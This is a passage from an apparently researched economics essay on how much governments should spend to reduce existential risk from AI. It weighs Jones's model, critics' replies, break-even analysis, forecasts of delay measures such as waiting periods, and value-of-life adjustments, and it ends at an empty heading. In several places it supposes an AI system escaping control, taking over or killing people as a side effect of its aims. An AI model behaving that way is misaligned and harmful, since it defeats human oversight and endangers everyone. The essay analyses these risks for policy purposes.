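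They may be right, because the curve Jones chose assigns little effect to small budgets and ties that effect to what an entire year's GDP would achieve. If a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk, the first $31 billion, a thousandth of GDP, eliminates only 0.07 percent of it. Real research programmes often begin with a few cheap and valuable projects and then run into sharply falling returns, which this curve cannot represent. At a VSL of $10 million, spending $31 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 110,000. In the central case, it lowers the probability by only about 1 in 290,000. If the first projects are three times as effective as that, they are worth funding, whatever the return on later spending.

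### Ten million simulations

Jones knows that his inputs are guesses, so he tests them with a Monte Carlo exercise. He solves the model 10 million times, each time drawing every input at random from its range in the first table, with all values in the range equally likely.

The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 percent across these runs. It is at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of them, zero in 33.1 percent, and somewhere in between in fewer than 2 percent, so the best budget in this model is nearly always either nothing or a very large sum. When Jones lets the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent and the share of runs in which the best budget is zero falls to 12.8 percent.

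These percentages reflect the ranges Jones picked and are not probabilities estimated from data. A reader who thinks a 0.1 percent risk is much more likely than a 2 percent risk would get more runs in which the best amount to spend is zero. The average is also a poor guide to policy, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which run matches reality. The best budget under that uncertainty generally differs from the average of the budgets that would be best if the government knew.

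The mismatch of units also affects the simulations. With consistent units, a rough calculation using the same ranges gives a best share of zero in more than four-fifths of the runs, instead of a third.

Jones has continued to use the original results. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he cited 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, as a minimum. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he said, but he thought it was far above current spending. In his August slides he was more cautious, describing a third of 1 percent, or $100 billion a year, as straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to break even, which is 3 percent of a 1 percent risk. In the central case, it would lower the risk by only about 0.011 points.

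### What counts as safety spending

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) meeting in July 2025. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he calls the paper "admirably bold" and praises Jones for working on an important problem despite a lack of data. Most of his objections concern what the symbols in the model stand for.

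The most damaging objection concerns x, the spending on safety. During the pandemic, people knew what the precautions were and economists could measure the lost output, but it is less clear what investment in AI safety consists of. Jones treats safety as something a society can buy without affecting AI development. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, because most of the proposals in a leading 2024 paper on managing AI risks would also affect how AI develops. A rule that a company must test a model for three months before releasing it would require paying testers, but going three months without the model may be the larger loss. Research that makes a system follow instructions reliably also makes it both safer and easier to sell, so part of any safety budget is product development.

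If the main way to lower the risk is to slow AI down, the model leaves out most of what people would give up, including lives that AI could save. Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), shows how large that loss could be. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked what chance people should accept. The answer was 33 percent if the value of extra consumption declines slowly as people get richer, and 2 percent or less if it declines faster. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, people would accept about 25 percent even in the second case, because it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or of AI. The 2025 paper sets this trade-off aside by assuming that AI will arrive anyway.

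Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the work at another NBER conference, goes further in his newsletter post *i think we will be ok*. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to curtail its improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, a budget for safety research is the wrong thing to calculate. But he overstates his case in saying there is only one method, since companies and governments already pay for security, testing and research into how models work. It is unclear whether those measures lower the risk by much.

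Lashkari noted that all AI investment came to about 1 percent of US GDP. That share has since grown, and Goldman Sachs forecasts that it will be 1.8 percent in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2028, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). A safety budget of 15.8 percent of GDP would be nearly nine times all the AI investment forecast for 2026. Even a budget of 1 percent would be more than half of it, and it is unclear who would do the work.

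Lashkari suggested climate change as a closer parallel than Covid-19. Climate trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete, and the United States spends an estimated 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing or limiting them. This is how much a rich democracy has been willing to spend on a slow, global danger, which is not necessarily how much it should spend.

Lashkari also questioned the 1 percent risk. People answering surveys about rare events tend to be overconfident and to react to how the question is framed, and he quoted two critics who thought the survey of AI researchers was slanted towards existential risk. This objection is weaker because Jones's central figure is already a fifth or less of the survey's median. Lashkari's other questions concern things the model leaves out. An existential catastrophe might leave everyone alive but without work or political power.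 Human extinction might also be worse than the sum of everyone's deaths. He added that people may dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones, and that society will learn about the danger as it adopts the technology.

### Other replies

Two replies dispute that a superintelligent AI would want to harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes the harm without considering a misaligned system's incentives. Gans argues that an AI would kill people because it thought they threatened its existence, but that people have no motive to threaten something so valuable to them. His argument covers only one reason for killing, so it doesn't apply to a system that wipes out humanity as a side effect of some other aim, or to people who use AI to make a virus, the other danger Jones has in mind. Gans thinks that malicious use deserves more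 attention.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that this kind of misuse could come before most of AI's economic benefits. Growth will accelerate only when machines can do nearly all the tasks in a chain of production, while an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. That would support his choice to value lives at today's level instead of assuming a much richer future. In an author's note to the paper's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones discloses that he has been on leave as a paid employee of Anthropic, an AI company, since 30 June 2026. The company first approached him after he had finished that paper, well after he wrote the model.

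A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* asks how much each dollar reduces risk, and notes that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's function excludes that possibility because it assumes that spending can be wasted but can't increase risk.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure, finding that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a catastrophe with only about a 1 percent probability. But they compare a future with the risk to one in which AI is certain to bring abundance, so the payment buys complete safety. They also assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, which makes the protected future extraordinarily rich. Their 10 percent is a ceiling on what safety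 could be worth, and does not show whether any programme could deliver it.

### What the United States pays to avoid asteroids

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on the paper, accepts that society should invest much more but doubts that the VSL describes how governments treat extinction. Her example is asteroid deflection, which already has a budget. By her estimate, the yearly chance that an asteroid destroys the United States or a large part of it was 2.4 in a million before the government began serious work on deflection in 2015, and that work has roughly halved it. Over ten years, this lowers the risk to each of 340 million people by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,080 lives in expectation. The programme cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

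Her figure is probably too low, because some of the risk she counts comes from asteroids that could destroy a city but would not kill 340 million people. If only the asteroids that could end civilisation count, the price rises to about $1.2 million per life, which is still far below any VSL in official use. Only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA, the US space agency, should not work on asteroid defence, so the small budget may reflect how little attention legislators pay to rare events more than any considered view about extinction.

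Chevalier also asks who would pay. In Jones's model, a representative person gets the whole benefit of their own spending, but a country that prevents extinction protects everybody else as well. Other countries then have a reason to let it pay, and if it slows its own AI industry, they also have a reason to speed theirs up. Jones sees the same problem among companies, where each reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down. These incentives don't change the best total for the world to spend, but they make the world much less likely to spend it. Jones has suggested taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

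### An optimum and a pass-or-fail test

Shulman and Thornley asked whether the benefits of one package exceeded its cost, which requires a single estimate of how far the package lowers the risk. Jones asked how much to spend, which requires knowing what every possible budget would achieve, including budgets hundreds of times larger than any that governments have tried.

The first-order condition avoids Ord's objection to the package test because it applies to the last dollar spent. It is a better rule, but Jones had even less evidence for its inputs.

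The two studies also differ on how much a given sum lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points across AI, pandemics and nuclear war. In Jones's central case, the same reduction in AI risk alone would cost about $10 trillion, 25 times as much. The worked example's programme, which lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, would in that case cost about $900 billion, nearly twice its $479 billion benefit. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, it would cost $40 billion, and the benefit would be about twelve times the cost.

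## How much risk the money removes

The results depend most on how much a dollar reduces the probability of catastrophe, and the two published estimates of this effect differ 25-fold. Moving from the bottom to the top of the HHS range for the VSL multiplies the benefits by 3.3. Assuming that a catastrophe kills everyone, instead of five in every nine people, multiplies them by 1.8, and discounting over ten years at 3 percent instead of 7 percent multiplies them by about 1.5. Together, these three changes raise the benefits less than ninefold.

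The effect of spending is also the input with the least evidence. Shulman and Thornley give a definite answer, but it rests on their judgement, and readers who don't share that judgement have nothing to check. Jones's range, from useless to almost completely effective, better reflects how little anyone knows, but it is too wide to rule much out. Even for nuclear war, which governments have studied for decades, Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about the likely effects of the measures they recommend.

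### Break-even analysis and terrorism

Analysts can work around this gap with break-even analysis, which involves calculating only how large the risk reduction would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommends this to agencies as "threshold analysis", but only as one aid to a decision.

The Department of Homeland Security has used the method for rules against terrorism, where attacks are rare and nobody can count the ones a rule prevents. In 2007 its border agency was preparing a rule on which documents people must show when they enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Americas. In the RAND working paper *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) calculated what the rule would have to achieve.

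The analysis used a model built for insurers, which covers dozens of kinds of attack on several thousand targets. The model multiplies the damage and casualties from each combination by its yearly probability, then adds the results to get the expected yearly loss from terrorism. The modelling company gets the probabilities by questioning experts twice a year about terrorists' intentions and capabilities. With casualties valued by willingness to pay, the expected loss was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year. The rule cost roughly $350 million a year, so it had to remove between 7 and 13 percent of the risk to break even.

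That range depends heavily on how likely attacks are. If the expected loss were half as large, the rule would have to remove 14 to 26 percent of the risk, and if it were twice as large, 3.5 to 6.6 percent. The model also omits indirect economic losses and most casualties who are not employees, so its estimate of the required reduction is probably too high. LaTourrette and Willis did not have to estimate how well the rule would work, but they still needed a probability of attack.

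The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reviewed the department's analysis of another rule, on security for large aircraft. Its reviewers thought break-even analysis was "about as good as it can do", because the benefits of averting terrorism are probably unmeasurable. Critics of security spending can use the method too. Writers in Slate used it to ask how many attacks would have to take place to justify the whole increase in American domestic security spending.

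The Center for Effective Government's *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security Policy* criticized the White House for holding health and environmental rules to rigid cost-benefit tests while its outgoing regulatory chief promised "a more practical and 'soft' test" for homeland security. A government that used break-even analysis for AI but demanded full estimates for water pollution would invite the same criticism.

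### Break-even analysis of the worked example

In the worked example, an AI catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans and each life is worth $14.1 million. Suppose the government pays $10 billion now to make a catastrophe in ten years less likely. The break-even point is:

risk reduction = cost ÷ (population × VSL × discount factor)

At a 3 percent discount rate, this is $10 billion ÷ (340 million × $14.1 million × 0.744), or about 1 in 360,000. At 7 percent, the discount factor is 0.508 and the result is about 1 in 240,000. With Shulman and Thornley's other inputs, the same VSL gave 1 in 130,000, mainly because they assume four in nine people survive.

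The second calculation uses spending of 1 percent of US GDP, about $310 billion, each year for ten years. For simplicity, it holds GDP constant and puts each payment at the end of its year and any catastrophe at the end of the decade. The table also includes a single payment of 1 percent of GDP today.

| Spending | Break-even at 3% | Break-even at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion now | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
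| 1% of GDP, once, now | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 1% of GDP a year for ten years | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 1,100 |

The programme in the worked example lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is far more than enough to justify spending $10 billion. It justifies a single payment of 1 percent of GDP at the lower discount rate but not at the higher one. To justify ten such payments, the reduction would have to be seven to nine times as large.

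Ord estimates the risk from AI at about 1.05 percent per decade. At that level of risk and a 3 percent discount rate, spending $10 billion has to remove about 1/3,750 of the risk to break even. Spending 1 percent of GDP every year has to remove 7 to 9 percent of it, about the same share that the border rule had to remove from the risk of terrorism. If the risk from AI is only 0.05 percent per decade, the larger budget can't break even whatever it funds, because it would have to remove more risk than there is. Break-even analysis is most conclusive when, as here, the threshold is higher than the whole risk.

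A low threshold is not evidence that a programme meets it. The method shows, as LaTourrette and Willis put it, "only what a regulation needs to achieve". The figure of 1 in 360,000 depends only on the cost and what is at stake, so it would be the same if the government spent the $10 billion on a programme that had no effect on the risk. With hundreds of millions of lives in the calculation, almost any programme can appear to need only a small reduction in risk to justify its cost.

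Even a government that only compares AI safety programmes with each other must estimate how much risk each one removes. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* allows this simpler method, called cost-effectiveness analysis, when a government has already decided that it must provide a benefit and only wants the cheapest way to do so.

### Evidence on what safety measures achieve

An agency could ask experts for the probability of catastrophe with and without a programme and take the difference. That difference might be informative for a very large programme, but for a $10 billion one, the experts would have to detect a change of 0.0003 percentage points. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, a change of wording moved the median by 5 percentage points, about 18,000 times as much.

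Laboratory results are firmer, but a researcher who shows that a safety technique works on today's models is still several steps from a probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an AI system escapes control and kills everyone, that a new technique would prevent one in ten such disasters, and that public money raises the chance of companies having the technique in time by 5 percentage points. The money then lowers the risk by:

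1% × 10% × 5% = 1 in 20,000

This reduction is easily enough to justify spending $10 billion. If each of the three numbers were ten times smaller, the reduction would be 1 in 20 million and the programme's benefits would be worth less than a fiftieth of its cost. Breaking the estimate up at least lets people argue about each part separately. The third number is the easiest to overlook. A programme gets credit only for what would not have happened without it, and companies have commercial reasons to develop some safety techniques themselves.

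Forecasters have recently tried to estimate a more tangible quantity, the time a measure adds before AI becomes dangerous. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, from November, and that Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely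 more than a few months apart.

A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who works there, discusses this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress.

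Lifland also estimated the effect of waiting periods, which bar a company from using a new model for AI research until some weeks after finishing it. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two of Lifland's colleagues, considers a stricter measure that would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable.

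| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
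| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

Measures of similar length can gain very different amounts of time. Delaying pretraining by six weeks gains 2 to 3 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about twice as long, because the company has to wait again for each new model. They consider this delay modest and attribute that to research continuing during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results are not independent.

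To turn any of these forecasts into a risk reduction, an analyst also needs to know how much safer an extra year of delay would make the world. If a year lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and shorter delays worked in proportion, two and a half days would lower it by about 1 in 15,000. In the worked example, at a 3 percent discount rate, that would be worth more than $240 billion, so an effect of 2 to 3 days is not necessarily trivial.

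But the 1 point is only an assumption, and people who have thought hard about it disagree about what a year would do. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more durable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years. If he is right, a few days may be worth almost nothing. However, the days measure only the postponement, so if Anthropic's extra security work stops someone from stealing the model, that benefit is additional.

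### Diminishing returns and the supply of researchers

Even a programme that clears its threshold easily can be much too large. Suppose the first $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and each further $10 billion achieves half as much as the one before. At a 3 percent discount rate, the sixth $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 320,000 and is just worth its cost, but the seventh is not, so the best budget is $60 billion. Yet the total benefits of a $700 billion budget would still exceed its total costs. Ord saw this weakness in testing a whole package. These figures are invented, but an oversized budget can pass the test whenever returns fall quickly and the lives at stake are worth quadrillions of dollars.

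The speed of spending also matters. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including equipment, 1 percent of GDP would pay for 310,000 of them. Anthropic's transfer of staff, a notable step for a leading company, involved a little over 100 people. Computing power could absorb some of the money, but a government that tried to spend the rest quickly would mostly bid up the salaries of people who already do this work. A budget that grew over several years would waste less, though the later money would be useless if the danger arrived first.

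Amodei now doubts that investment alone can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he writes that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up. If he is right, the same money removes more risk when AI advances more slowly, so an estimate of what $10 billion achieves has to specify how fast AI is advancing while the government spends it.

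### Spending that could raise the risk

Break-even analysis usually assumes that safety spending will, at worst, remove no risk, but the spending can also raise the risk by making models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count computing work towards their cap if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define.

Anthropic's strategy has this problem. Amodei argues that a careful company leading the field can pull its rivals towards safer practices, for example because job candidates who turn those rivals down tell them why. He also acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field". He believes the company's record supports the strategy overall, but he runs the company, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic.

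Restrictions can also move a risk instead of reducing it. LaTourrette and Willis point out that when a government protects one kind of target, terrorists may choose another. Similarly, a rule that slows only the most careful AI companies could let less careful ones, or companies in another country, take the lead.

With a threshold as low as 1 in 360,000, the main uncertainty is whether a programme helps at all. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and will either lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount. It breaks even if the chance that it helps is about 51.4 percent. At 50 percent its expected benefit is zero, and at 49 percent it does expected harm worth about $7 billion, on top of its cost. People who are confident that safety research does more good than harm can reasonably find the case for spending $10 billion easy, but the low threshold is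 no reassurance to people who lack that confidence.

### Costs outside the budget

A cost-benefit analysis should count all costs, no matter who bears them, and the government's own spending may be the smallest part. In November 2024 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed a rule requiring nearly 300 railway, bus and pipeline operators to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. It estimated the cost at $2.16 billion over ten years, of which $14 million, less than 1 percent, would fall on TSA.

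When the government pays, each dollar of revenue costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some work and investment. If the extra loss were 25 cents per dollar, a $10 billion programme would cost $12.5 billion, and its break-even point at a 3 percent discount rate would rise from 1 in 360,000 to about 1 in 285,000. This extra cost is small next to the uncertainty about what the programme achieves.

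The cost of slowing AI down could be much larger. Lashkari's objection that safety measures also affect AI development applies most strongly to waiting periods and limits on computing power, because they work by slowing it. A rule that left GDP 1 percent lower for a single year would cost about $310 billion, 31 times as much as the $10 billion programme, even if the government spent nothing on it. Some of the loss might be recoverable. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company moves computing power away from improving its models and uses most of it to serve customers, whose share of the company's computing power rises from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would get more use out of existing models but wait longer for better ones.

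Waiting could also cause deaths. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a year's delay caused 300,000 more American deaths from disease. Ignoring when the deaths occur, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points to prevent as many American deaths as it caused. That is more than 300 times the reduction needed to justify $10 billion of spending at a 3 percent discount rate.

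## Whether the standard value of a life fits an AI catastrophe

Every estimate so far multiplies expected deaths by a VSL that economists measured on small, everyday risks. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* gives the example of a policy that lowers a person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 in a year. The VSL might need adjusting for AI, which could pose a much larger risk to each person, and for a catastrophe that could kill people of all ages together, at a time when incomes are very different. In the worked example, where a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 is worth $479 billion before discounting, most of the adjustments change the result by a quarter or less, but a premium for dreaded deaths or very fast income growth changes it by more.

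### The size of the risk

Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to the average American, but many people don't have $100,000. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, put the median American household's income at about $60,000 a year and its wealth at about $95,000, most of it in the home. At the central HHS value, the payment for avoiding the same risk would be $141,000.

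Hammitt worked out how quickly willingness to pay falls behind as the risk reduction grows. In the standard model, a person with wealth w has a probability s of surviving the year. Wealth gives them wellbeing u(w) if they live and v(w) if they die, through what they leave to others. Their VSL is:

VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) ÷ (s × u′(w) + (1 − s) × v′(w))

A person's value of a statistical life (VSL) is what they gain by surviving divided by the wellbeing they expect to lose by giving up a dollar. The VSL falls as the person buys more safety, for two reasons. Each payment makes them poorer, so the next dollar is harder to give up. A safer person is also more likely to be alive to miss the money.

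The speed of the fall depends mainly on the elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which it rises when wealth rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1 and the person puts no value on bequests, the most they would pay for a reduction of δ is:

payment = w × [1 − (1 + δ/s)^(−s × VSL/w)]

Hammitt's results for a person with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a 1 percent risk of dying that year are:

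| Risk reduction | VSL × risk reduction | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

An elasticity of 10 is far above any published estimate. Yet Hammitt doubts that anyone with $60,000 would pay $48,600, since similar households already spend about $54,000 a year, a third of it on housing. People may limit the share of income they spend on safety. Or the model may be right, and people would give up nearly everything to stay alive. In a survey Hammitt cites, people who imagined having a fatal disease valued an increase in their chance of a cure five times as much, on average, as an equal increase in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

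The worked example avoids most of this difficulty because it lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 10,000. With the central HHS value, Hammitt's formula reduces the payment from $1,410 to about $1,390 per person, and the total from $479 billion to $474 billion. Even with an elasticity of 10, the total is $430 billion. The correction is larger for Shulman and Thornley's less cautious estimate, which lowers each American's risk by about 0.28 percentage points. With an elasticity of 1, the estimated benefits fall by 23 percent, and the ratio of benefits to costs drops from 20 to about 15.

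These figures assume that people pay out of one year's resources. If they could draw on ten years of income ($600,000), the same formula would make avoiding a 1 percent risk worth about $92,000. Governments can spread costs this way by borrowing. Jones's $100,000 is therefore a reasonable approximation for a programme that people pay for over a decade, but a poor one if they must pay within a year.

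The starting risk matters much less than the size of the reduction. Someone with a 10 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would pay at least as much as other people to lower it by 0.01 percentage points, and perhaps slightly more. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, explain this with an analogy from two earlier economists. A person forced to play Russian roulette should pay more to remove one bullet when there are five than when there are two, because with five they will probably die and have no use for the money. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. At a 10 percent risk it raises the VSL by at most 11 percent, and it is largest when money is worthless after death, as it would be if the catastrophe left no heirs.

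When a government values reductions in the risk of death separately, it overstates their combined value more if the reductions are large. At an elasticity of 1, ten reductions of 1 in 1,000 valued separately add up to $92,100 per person, but the same person would pay only $48,600 for all ten together.

Surveys have not settled how the amount people will pay changes with the size of the risk. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite a review of 405 survey-based studies, fewer than a fifth of which found that people offered more for larger reductions in risk. They propose asking about risks of several percent, which people understand better, and then correcting for the effects of income and starting risk. They have tested this method only on simulated answers.

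### Age and years of life

An analyst can also count years of life instead of lives. HHS derives its value of a statistical life year (VSLY) from the VSL by using a 40-year-old, because 40 is the average age in the studies behind its VSL. According to Kearsley, a 40-year-old American has 40.7 years left on average. Discounting makes those years equivalent to 23.1 years at a 3 percent rate and 13.7 at 7 percent:

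$14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000 per year of life

$14.1 million ÷ 13.7 ≈ $1,030,000 per year of life

The higher discount rate gives the higher value per year because it divides the same $14.1 million among fewer discounted years. Without discounting, a year of life is worth about $346,000. A year in full health is worth about $420,000, more than four times the $100,000 that Shulman and Thornley used in the check their package barely passed.

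Counting years of life instead of lives matters most when a danger falls on one age group, as Covid-19 did. If an event killed everyone, the average age of the victims would be close to 40. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 14.6 billion remaining years comes to about 44 years per American, or 9 percent more than HHS's 40-year-old has left. Discounting shrinks or reverses that difference because it reduces the value of distant years the most, and young people have more of those years.

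Jones makes a larger adjustment for age, cutting the VSL by a quarter because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. The same cut would reduce the worked example to about $360 billion. This cut is correct if only people alive today count, but the average age of the population does not rise by ten years in a decade. HHS values deaths in the year they occur and makes no such cut.

Age may also affect how much people will pay for the same reduction in risk. Older people have fewer years to protect, but they may have less use for their money. In the models that Hammitt reviews, the VSL at 40 is between 2 and 12 times the VSL at 75, while surveys usually find a ratio below 2. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises against adjusting for age because the evidence is too weak.

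American agencies have tried adjusting the VSL for age in both directions and backed away both times. EPA once valued people over 65 at 37 percent less than younger adults, and the outcry over its use of this "senior discount" in 2003 has discouraged other agencies from repeating it. In April 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18 in sensitivity analyses, to $26 million. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, objecting that the doubling rested on four surveys, two of them from outside the United States, and that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday (Federal Register, 2026).

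Neither policy would change the result of the worked example much. Children are a little over a fifth of Americans, so doubling their value would raise the benefit to about $580 billion, and the discount for people over 65 would lower it to about $450 billion. The commission's other reasons may matter more for AI. It feared that a new multiplier would look like a way to inflate benefits and would make its rules easier to overturn in court. An agency that created a special VSL for AI catastrophe would run the same risks.

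### The way people die

People will pay more to avoid some deaths than others. Hammitt cites estimates that preventing a death from cancer is worth one to three times as much as preventing one from a road accident or another cause. In one set of focus groups, people's values for preventing murder and various accidental deaths differed by up to a factor of five, with higher values for the deaths they dreaded more. People tend to dread dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and AI catastrophe fits that description well.

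The cancer premium probably doesn't carry over to an AI catastrophe, however. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* finds that most of the premium comes from the illness that precedes death rather than from the dread of dying of cancer. An engineered disease might cause similar suffering, but other kinds of AI catastrophe could kill quickly. The OECD also found higher values for cancer but recommends against a premium, because cancers vary too much for analysts to apply one consistently.

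A study of SARS, a deadly coronavirus, may be a closer parallel. During the 2003 epidemic, researchers asked roughly 1,500 people in Taiwan what they would pay for a hypothetical vaccine. The answers implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, about 1.5 to 6 times the values from an earlier Taiwanese survey about fatal lung disease from air pollution. Hammitt asks whether such answers reflect considered judgment or panic. He thinks the evidence on dread and similar factors could support anything from leaving the VSL unchanged to doubling it or more. Doubling it would raise the figure in the worked example to about $960 billion.

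People also dislike not knowing how large a risk is. One survey about living near a railway that carried nuclear waste implies that people would want about 1.8 times as much compensation for a risk somewhere between zero and 2 percent as for a risk of exactly 1 percent. The case for adding a premium for AI on these grounds is weak, even though estimates of the risk differ widely, because the effect of the spending is also uncertain. When people are unsure whether a protective measure works, their dislike of unknown probabilities need not make them pay more for it.

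### Income and growth

HHS raises the VSL in proportion to income, which means an income elasticity of 1. If real earnings grow by 1.117 percent a year, as HHS expects, the worked example is worth $530 billion in 2035.

Much of the evidence points to a lower elasticity. Surveys that compare richer and poorer people generally produce estimates below 1, and often below 0.5. Reviews that combine wage studies give 0.5 to 1. Studies that follow one population over time have found higher values: 1.5 to 2 for the United States between 1940 and 1980, and 3 for the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016. The OECD recommends 1, with 0.5 as a check for rich countries. At ordinary growth rates the choice makes little difference, since an elasticity of 0.5 gives $504 billion for 2035.

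The choice matters much more if AI makes people far richer. In growth models like Jones's, the elasticity follows from θ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Lashkari gives the formula:

elasticity = θ + 1 ÷ (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption)

If a year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption, Jones's θ of 2 implies an income elasticity of the value of life of about 2.2. Working backwards from elasticities of 0.5 to 1, Lashkari finds a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8. If AI doubles incomes before the danger arrives, the worked example is worth about $680 billion with an elasticity of 0.5, $960 billion with 1, and $1.9 trillion with 2.

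Those figures assume that people are already rich when they pay. If the government spends the money now and the growth comes later, survival is worth more to people, but they have no extra money to pay for it. With θ at 2, and consumption measured so that today's level is 1, the wellbeing from a year of life is 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today and approaches 7 as people get richer, but never reaches it. The prospect of unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of surviving by at most a sixth, which would take the worked example to about $560 billion. A lower θ or longer lives would allow a larger increase.

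AI could also make many people poorer. Hammitt shows that a temporary loss of income should lower the VSL only slightly, but a lasting loss lowers it more. Average income could also rise faster than most people's incomes. In the United States, median disposable income is already only 80 percent of the mean, so with an income elasticity of 1, a VSL based on the median would be a fifth lower than one based on the mean.

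### Surviving when nearly everyone else dies

Workers who accept more pay for a dangerous job expect their families and friends to be alive if they survive. They might value their own survival much less after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, which economists call a common-fate preference.

The standard value of a statistical life (VSL) would overstate the benefit of a shelter that kept one family alive while everyone else died, because the family's life would be much worse than the VSL assumes. A programme that prevents the catastrophe preserves ordinary life for everybody, so the VSL needs no reduction. Hammitt notes that a preference for sharing other people's fate makes the VSL higher when people's risks rise and fall together, because survivors are then more likely to have company.

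In the worked example, a catastrophe kills everyone, so there are no survivors whose losses the standard calculation could miss. Shulman and Thornley assume that four in nine Americans would survive, but they count no loss to those people. If survivors' lives were worth half as much afterwards as before, including that loss would raise the benefits by 40 percent, from $646 billion to about $900 billion in the cautious calculation.

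### Measuring wellbeing instead of money

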